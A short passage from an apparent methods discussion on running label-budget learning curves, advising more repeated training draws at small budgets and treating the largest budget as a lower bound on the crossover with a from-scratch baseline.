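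The full curve takes the most computation, because it includes training runs at the largest label budgets. A study that can't run many draws at every budget can run more at the small ones, where scores vary most, and fewer at the large ones. If the baseline trained from scratch is still behind at the largest budget, the study can report that budget as a lower limit for the crossover.
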